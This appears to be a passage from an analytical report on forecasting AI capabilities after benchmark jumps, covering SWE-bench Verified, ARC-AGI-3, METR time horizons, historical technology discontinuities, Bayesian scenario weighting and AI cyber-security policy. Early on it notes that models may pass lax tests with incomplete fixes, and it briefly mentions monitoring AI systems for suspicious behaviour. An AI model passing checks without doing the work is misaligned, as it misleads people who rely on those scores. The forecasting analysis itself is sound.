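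Models can pass some of the broken problems. If they couldn't, no model could have scored much above 70%, but one reached 80.3%, or about 587 problems solved. OpenAI's automated review marked 200 problems as broken, which leaves 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the model's successes were on broken problems. Human engineers marked 249 as broken, which raises the minimum to 105. Some of these successes may be undeserved, because one kind of flaw is a test so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

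METR's software time horizons kept doubling every few months. This is better evidence that programming did not stall than the slow rise on SWE-bench Verified or the fast rise on its successor, neither of which is a clean measure of progress. The apparent stall on SWE-bench Verified came mostly from the benchmark itself. A forecaster who sees scores flatten should look for an audit of the failed tasks before lowering the forecast for the whole domain.

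### ARC-AGI and the return to zero

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether AI can learn unfamiliar tasks that people find easy. Scores on the first version jumped in December 2024 with OpenAI's o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, has released harder versions as AI has improved, and each new version can make AI look less capable than before.

The third version appeared in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based environments, similar to small video games, that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In the foundation's tests, people could solve every environment. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, although the first two versions were effectively saturated, as The Decoder reports. Models released shortly afterwards did no better. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3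 shows there is still a huge gap* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

The low scores lasted less than six months. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's memory features. With the standard software, the model has to choose which notes to carry from one turn to the next. The other software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

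| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored from 17.5% to 99.9%. Under the standard software, more reasoning generally helped. With the memory features, the model scored 96.7% even without reasoning. Much of its difficulty was therefore in keeping track of what it had learned, a problem that software could largely solve. Running GPT-5.5 with the same memory features would show how much of the rise since the spring came from the new model.

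ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs, because a player who understands a game quickly wastes few moves. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and thought that AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. It expected this gap to last longer than it did. With the memory features and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

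The model was still much more expensive than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Of the benchmark's 135 environments, 25 are public, so the separate set used for these scores contains at most 110. The run therefore cost at least $171 per environment, compared with about $13 for each game a human participant attempted, before bonuses. Progress on cost can remain stalled after scores start improving again, but one model isn't enough to tell how fast the cost is falling.

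Progress on ARC-AGI therefore continued, even though scores returned to low levels twice after the first jump. The launch score of under 1% was accurate, but it was no guide to how long the gap would last. ARC Prize warns against reading too much into the new result. The environments have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack.

### Tasks that depend on judgement

Progress may be more likely to stall where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good, because reinforcement learning works best with fast, clear feedback. For example, the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear, and experts may still disagree about it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the lack of such feedback as the reason reinforcement learning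 is harder to apply outside fields like programming and mathematics.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included some tasks of this kind. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none good enough to use. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks with checkable answers, the best models could by then complete work that takes a person about a week.

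The results do not show that progress on judgement has stalled. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a substantial improvement on a year earlier, when it had rated all models "clearly below the bar". However, Opus 5.5 evidently did not produce a design that the staff wanted to use.

The evidence supports the conclusion that models are currently weaker at this kind of work, but not Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at it. Measuring the rate of improvement would take numerical scores over several releases, and METR has only a few tasks with such scores. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain hard to establish. All-or-nothing scoring could also hide progress if METR counts only the designs its staff would use.

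Judgement may also help explain the gap between METR's original tasks and OpenAI's own research work. But real tasks also involve unclear instructions and existing projects, which could contribute to the gap.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. For now, forecasters have no measured growth rate for such work.

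### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) offers a larger set of historical cases. It looked for sudden advances in technologies from bridges to explosives and measured each by the years of normal progress it replaced. Suppose a record that normally grows by two units a year stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. That gain would normally take 100 years, so it arrived 95 years early.

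The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it put progress at least 10 years ahead of the earlier trend, large if it put progress at least 100 years ahead, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 substantial discontinuities from 63 events. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

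AI Impacts treats these frequencies as a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump, because the researchers chose trends that they thought were likely to contain large discontinuities. It also warns that the data probably contain many small errors. The study is more useful for showing what can happen after a jump than for estimating how often jumps occur.

In several cases, progress became much faster:

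| Measure | Rate before | Rate after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | 0.41 kelvin per year | 5.7 kelvin per year | 14 |
| Flight airspeed record | 16 mph per year | 129 mph per year | 8 |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph per year | 164 mph per year | 91 |

In these cases the rate of progress changed, and the size of the first jump was a poor guide to that change. The aircraft that began the faster growth in airspeed was only 19 years ahead of the trend and the superconductor was 140 years ahead, but both rates rose by fairly similar factors. In land speed, the first jet-propelled vehicle came just before the rate changed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests that superconductors are a striking case of a new technology bringing a new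 rate of progress more than a single leap. A material discovered in 1986 superconducted at about 30 kelvin, roughly the limit theory had predicted. The next year another material from the same family passed 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125.

Progress stalled for a long time after other jumps. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt was 62.5 metres tall, compared with about 13 metres for the tallest earlier structures. Within about a century, the record reached 146.5 metres. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. An observer would have seen a slope change 50 years after Djoser but a stall 500 years after it.

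The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about 40 years. Engineers could build a ship that size, but there wasn't enough demand for it. The Great Eastern apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Progress also stalled after the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858. The next working cable came eight years later, mostly because the project lacked backing.

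A large jump is also not always followed by another. Of the 12 trends with at least one large, robust discontinuity, two had a second. That is 17%, but with so few trends the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 48%, and it doesn't account for how the researchers chose the trends. Some trends had short records, so a second discontinuity would have been hard to find.

Grace's account of transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can cause a sudden change in a record. Early aircraft were about as fast as the best ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed grew along with their range, and the first aircraft to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Until then, the record had risen slowly as liners improved, because aircraft that could not complete the trip did not count. A forecaster who had followed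 both range and speed could have seen the change coming, much as partial credit can reveal progress on a task that models do not yet finish.

The study includes two AI cases, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. One is AlexNet, the image recognition system that won a major contest in 2012. AI Impacts compared it with only two years of earlier results. The other is chess programs, whose ratings AI Impacts tracked from 1984 to 2018.

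Recent jumps in AI are also much smaller on this scale. Claude Mythos Preview was only three or four months ahead of the trend in general ability, and about seven months ahead on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AI Impacts would not count either as a discontinuity. Its cases show that growth may speed up or stop after a jump, but they are a poor basis for numerical forecasts about the next AI release.

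### How much a few cases can support

The choice of stalls is as selective as the choice of cases that continued, so the share of these cases that stalled is not a sound estimate of the probability of a stall. Driverless vehicles, for example, are well known partly because people waited so long for them. Even an unbiased sample of four jumps with one stall would leave the true share of stalls anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

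ARC-AGI-3 also adds little independent evidence, because GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved it, produced leading results in mathematics and cybersecurity too.

Even a few cases can disprove a simple rule. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for only months, although the test's designers expected a longer gap. In driving, success on a demanding test came more than a decade before a commercial service. On SWE-bench Verified, scores flattened while programming ability continued to improve.

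None of these is a clear example of AI models going from solving almost none of a sound test to solving most of it, then staying well below its ceiling for years. Such cases may exist but would be hard to find, because developers soon stop reporting benchmarks that no longer show progress. A forecaster should allow for a long stall without claiming to know how common it is.

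## How should the next forecast be made after a jump?

The evidence after a jump is weak in several ways. It consists of two or three scores, a general trend with a longer history, a few past cases, and the opinions of experts who have often underestimated progress. A forecaster can use all of it by writing down several explanations of the jump, working out what each predicts, and weighting the predictions.

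### A procedure in seven steps

1. Fix the target. Name the test, the date and the models that count, along with the token budget, the agent software and whether safeguards are on.
2. Check for measurement causes. Run the older model under the new conditions, give partial credit, and read the failed attempts for faulty tasks.
3. Choose a scale. Log-odds suit success rates and doublings suit time horizons. Near a ceiling, switch to a harder test or to time and cost.
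4. Take a starting probability from past cases.
5. Write down rival scenarios that predict different results.
6. Give each scenario a weight and combine their predictions.
7. Change the weights when the next result arrives.

The first step, defining what is being forecast, is harder than it looks. Anthropic had to clarify its threshold for AI-driven research in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. A forecast of when a model will cross such a threshold can't be scored until people agree on what the threshold means.

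For the fourth step, Laplace's rule of succession gives a reasonable starting probability when there are few cases. If s of n comparable jumps ended in a stall, the chance that the next one will is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one stall in four cases gives a 33% chance that the next case will stall, and no stalls in four gives 17%, so a short run of successes never rules out a stall. The rule assumes that the cases are a fair sample, but the known jumps are not. A forecaster should therefore revise this estimate readily when new evidence arrives.

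In the fifth step, scenarios are useful only if they lead to different measurable results. After a jump, a level shift and a slope change can fit the existing points equally well, so the forecaster should keep both and work out what each implies for the next release.

### Why combine forecasts?

In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a smaller error than either set alone. Their reasoning applies to any two forecasts whose errors partly cancel. If both have error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

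σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two forecasts cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. AI forecasts are often closer to the second case. In forecasts for the end of 2025, a survey and a set of fitted curves made almost the same errors on two benchmarks, so averaging them would hardly have helped. A forecaster gains more by adding a method whose errors have different causes, such as a study of where attempts fail.

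Simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat in practice. James Stock and Mark Watson found this in 2004 when they compared ways of combining forecasts of economic growth in seven countries. The usual explanation is that, although the more accurate forecast should in theory get more weight, the weights have to be estimated, and errors in them can cancel the benefit. After a jump there is almost no record to estimate weights from, so round, nearly equal weights are a sensible start.

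Bayesian model averaging applies the same idea to rival models of one process. Statisticians developed it because choosing a single model and then ignoring the doubt about that choice makes forecasts overconfident. Each scenario k gives a full probability distribution for the outcome y, and the forecast is their weighted sum:

P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + w₃P₃(y)

When new data arrive, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of those data under its scenario, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The weighted sum of the forecasts keeps each scenario's full spread. Some forecasters in 2025 and 2026 instead picked a single figure halfway between two trends, which loses that spread unless the forecaster also widens the range.

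### An illustration with AISI's cyber horizons

The following example illustrates the method using the situation in May 2026, when AISI had just published its cyber time horizons. Several of its inputs are assumptions.

AISI estimated in February that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend. The forecast here is for the 80% horizon of the best new model in November, as a multiple of the May level. A multiple is easier to forecast than a number of hours because the two models' horizons were almost unknown.

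AISI gave no figure for their lead over the old line. The example assumes a factor of two, or one doubling, which puts them 4.7 months ahead. Three scenarios follow:

| Scenario | Calculation | Growth by November | In doublings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend line | 2^(6/4.7) / 2 | 1.2 times | 0.28 | 25% |
| Old pace from the new level | 2^(6/4.7) | 2.4 times | 1.28 | 50% |
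| Faster pace, doubling every 3 months | 2^(6/3) | 4.0 times | 2.00 | 25% |

A three-month doubling time would be about 1.6 times as fast as the old rate. That speedup is similar to the one between AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months and its February estimate of 4.7 months. The weights are a judgement. The middle scenario gets half the weight because it requires neither a reversal of the jump nor another acceleration.

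Real results will scatter around each central value, because models differ, release dates slip and measurements are noisy. The example assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so about two-thirds of results fall within a factor of 1.4 of the scenario's prediction. The chance that growth stays below some factor g is then:

P(growth < g) = sum of w × Φ((log₂ g − m) / 0.5)

Here w is a scenario's weight, m is its growth in doublings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median is the value of g at which the sum reaches 50%, and the 80% interval runs from the value of g where the sum is 10% to the value where it is 90%. With the weights above, the median is 2.4 and the interval runs from 1.1 to 4.6.

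Other people could reasonably choose different weights:

| Weights (old line, old pace, faster pace) | Median growth | 80% interval | Chance of at least fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.6 times | 0.9 to 3.6 | 7% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2.4 times | 1.1 to 4.6 | 16% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 5.6 | 32% |

The median doubles from the first row to the last, while the chance of fourfold growth more than quadruples. The weights therefore matter most for questions about extreme outcomes, which planners often ask. A forecaster should publish the weights next to the result so readers can substitute their own.

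The assumed lead affects the median less than the lower end of the interval. If the two models were three times above the old line, the median would stay at 2.4, but the lower end would fall from 1.1 to 0.7. A value below 1 means the best new model is weaker than the leaders in May.

### Updating on the next result

Suppose that in November the best new model has a horizon four times the May level. The relative likelihood in the table is the probability of that result under each scenario divided by its probability under the faster scenario, which predicted it exactly.

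| Scenario | Weight before | Relative likelihood | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend line | 25% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Old pace from the new level | 50% | 0.35 | 0.176 | 41% |
| Faster pace | 25% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 59% |

The result almost rules out a return to the old line, but it only weakly distinguishes the other two scenarios, because fourfold growth would take only fairly ordinary luck at the old pace. Someone who had given the faster scenario a 10% probability would now give it 48%, and someone who had given it 60% would now give it 85%.

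Their forecasts for the following six months would still move closer together. From the new level, the three sets of weights give median growth of 3.1, 3.3 and 3.8 times, compared with original medians of 1.6 to 3.2. These figures assume the fourfold growth was real. If part of it was measurement error, the next result would probably be lower.

Measuring after three months would help less, because expected growth by then is 1.6 times at the old pace and 2.0 times at the faster pace, a gap smaller than the assumed noise. A doubling measured at that point would favour the faster pace by only 1.3 to 1, compared with 2.8 to 1 for the fourfold result after six months.

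Bayes' rule can also make a forecaster too sure of a scenario that fits the result poorly. Eightfold growth would raise the weight on the faster pace to 96%, even though that scenario predicted only half as much growth. The original forecast gave such a result less than a 1% chance. After such an unlikely result, it is better to add a scenario, such as a second jump or a change in the test, and start the weighting again.

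AISI could not have made this measurement with the tasks it had in May, because the best models already solved nearly all the long ones.

### Deciding with a wide forecast

A planner often doesn't need to know the most likely outcome. If preparing costs C and avoids a loss of L should the capability arrive, preparing is worthwhile on average when:

p > C / L

Here p is the chance that the capability arrives in time to matter. Suppose fourfold growth in the horizon would make a particular attack practical. If preparation costs a twentieth of the loss, the threshold for p is 5%, and all three sets of weights in the example support preparing. If it costs half the loss, none of them do. The choice of weights changes the decision only when preparation costs between 7% and 32% of the loss.

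C is hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from acting too early is spread out and delayed, which makes it harder to see and attribute than the harm from acting too late. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back tools for defenders and discourage research, and nobody can count the research that never happens. They also warn that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any level of precaution.

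They recommend starting with measures that are useful however fast AI progresses, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate models. For dangerous capabilities, they would plan for the shorter plausible timelines, because building an evaluation team too early does much less harm than being caught unprepared. For changes in the labour market, they would prepare the means to respond in advance but act mainly on observed effects. The same forecast can therefore justify acting early in one policy area and waiting in another.

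### How often to test, and with what

The same scenarios can set a testing schedule. If a threshold is some number of doublings away, the longest safe interval between tests is roughly:

doublings to the threshold × fastest plausible doubling time − time needed to respond

Suppose a threshold is two doublings away, at four times the current horizon, and safeguards take three months to prepare. If the doubling time is three months, the next test should come within three months. If it is 4.7 months, the test could wait more than six. The schedule should follow the faster doubling time even if it has only a 25% weight, because an extra round of tests usually costs little.

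No testing schedule is enough on its own, since one release can cover two doublings. Evaluators also need to test unfinished versions, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. Constantin reports that AISI also tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI launched it. Testing before launch leaves at least a few days in which a bad result could affect the launch.

Evaluators also need a harder test ready before models saturate the current one. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it.

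While the designers spend five months building the test, the horizon grows 2.1-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months and 3.2-fold if it doubles every three. For the test to remain useful for six months after that, it has to suit models with five to 13 times the horizon of those available when the work began. A test with a single level of difficulty is likely to be too easy or too hard, which is a reason to include several.

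### Thresholds that count expected progress

Some developers' safety policies now allow a forecast to trigger a commitment. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up. It applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of baseline progress in one year. AI's contribution to research must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

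On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and had not observed the doubling in current models. A system card dated the day before said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

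The argument for counting expectations is that benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. For example, Anthropic warned in an October filing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added in a November filing that this had already happened to it.

Observed data would not have settled the matter either. When METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold of a twofold speed-up, its calculation from the company's private figures gave 1.97. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned towards "not yet". Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later assessment, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's estimate was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so the true value is almost as likely to be below two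 as above it, even before allowing for differences between METR's baseline and the policy's. Proof would have required many more releases.

A threshold that takes expected progress into account is easier to accept when crossing it leads to moderate steps. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap once the threshold is crossed. According to Zinner, the company's plans include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. These measures would be useful even if the expected acceleration came late, so a mistaken forecast would do relatively little harm.

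Outsiders cannot judge the forecast because, as Zinner notes, the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included forecasts of metrics for future models. The filing also does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Nobody will be able to score the forecast, which weakens the incentive to make it carefully.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a forecast that others can check. Under its 2025 chapter on safety and security, signatories must define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A weighted set of scenarios would fit this requirement well. The estimates would be more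 useful if regulators also recorded how accurate they were.

Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about tying action to thresholds. They recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, but advise against triggers that set off a fixed response. Policy did not change dramatically when AI passed many milestones that had once seemed remarkable, partly because people disagreed at the time about what each one meant. Anthropic's threshold is somewhere in between, since it commits the company to a set of goals but lets the company judge when the condition holds.

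### Official advice and the risk of false alarms

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risks. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing the calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' news site summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027, because they trail the frontier by four to six months.

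GPT-6 Astra was released in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If open models repeat the jump four to six months after these releases, they would do so between January and May 2027. The NCSC's forecast of "during 2027" is wider, which is sensible because open models might take longer.

The advice doesn't depend on the exact date. The NCSC wants organisations to take systems off the internet that don't need to be there, patch the rest within hours, replace equipment they can't monitor, and keep tested backups. It acknowledges that this advice is not new. It also says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Most of these measures also help against ordinary attackers, so they would be useful even if open models took much longer to catch up. Patching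 within hours has the biggest downside, because hurried patches can cause failures.

One objection to acting on forecasts is that it invites false alarms, and the events of 2026 partly support it. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive warned in early November of an unprecedented rise in incidents, and that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found.

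Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Dismissing the June warning in September or early November would therefore have been premature. But the later report only partly vindicates the warning. The NCSC gave no figure in the reported remarks, and it was assessing a danger it had predicted itself. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and their tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI had made attacks faster and cheaper, but it had not transformed cyber operations.

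Some false alarms are unavoidable if people act on small probabilities. If a planner prepares for every event with a 10% chance, about nine in ten of those events won't happen, but preparing for each one may still be justified. A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it predicted. The record number of patches may have stopped some attacks, which would make the quiet summer partly a success, but the available figures cannot show how many were stopped.

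Still, people stop responding to repeated alarms, and the simple decision rule doesn't account for this. Forecasters can limit the problem by matching the response to the probability, starting with the least disruptive measures and moving to more disruptive ones only as the evidence grows. They can also attach a probability and an end date to each warning. The June warning of "within months" has neither, so it can never be clearly wrong. If it had both, an organisation that had moved to emergency patching would know when to review that decision, and could check afterwards whether the people who issued the warning deserved its trust.
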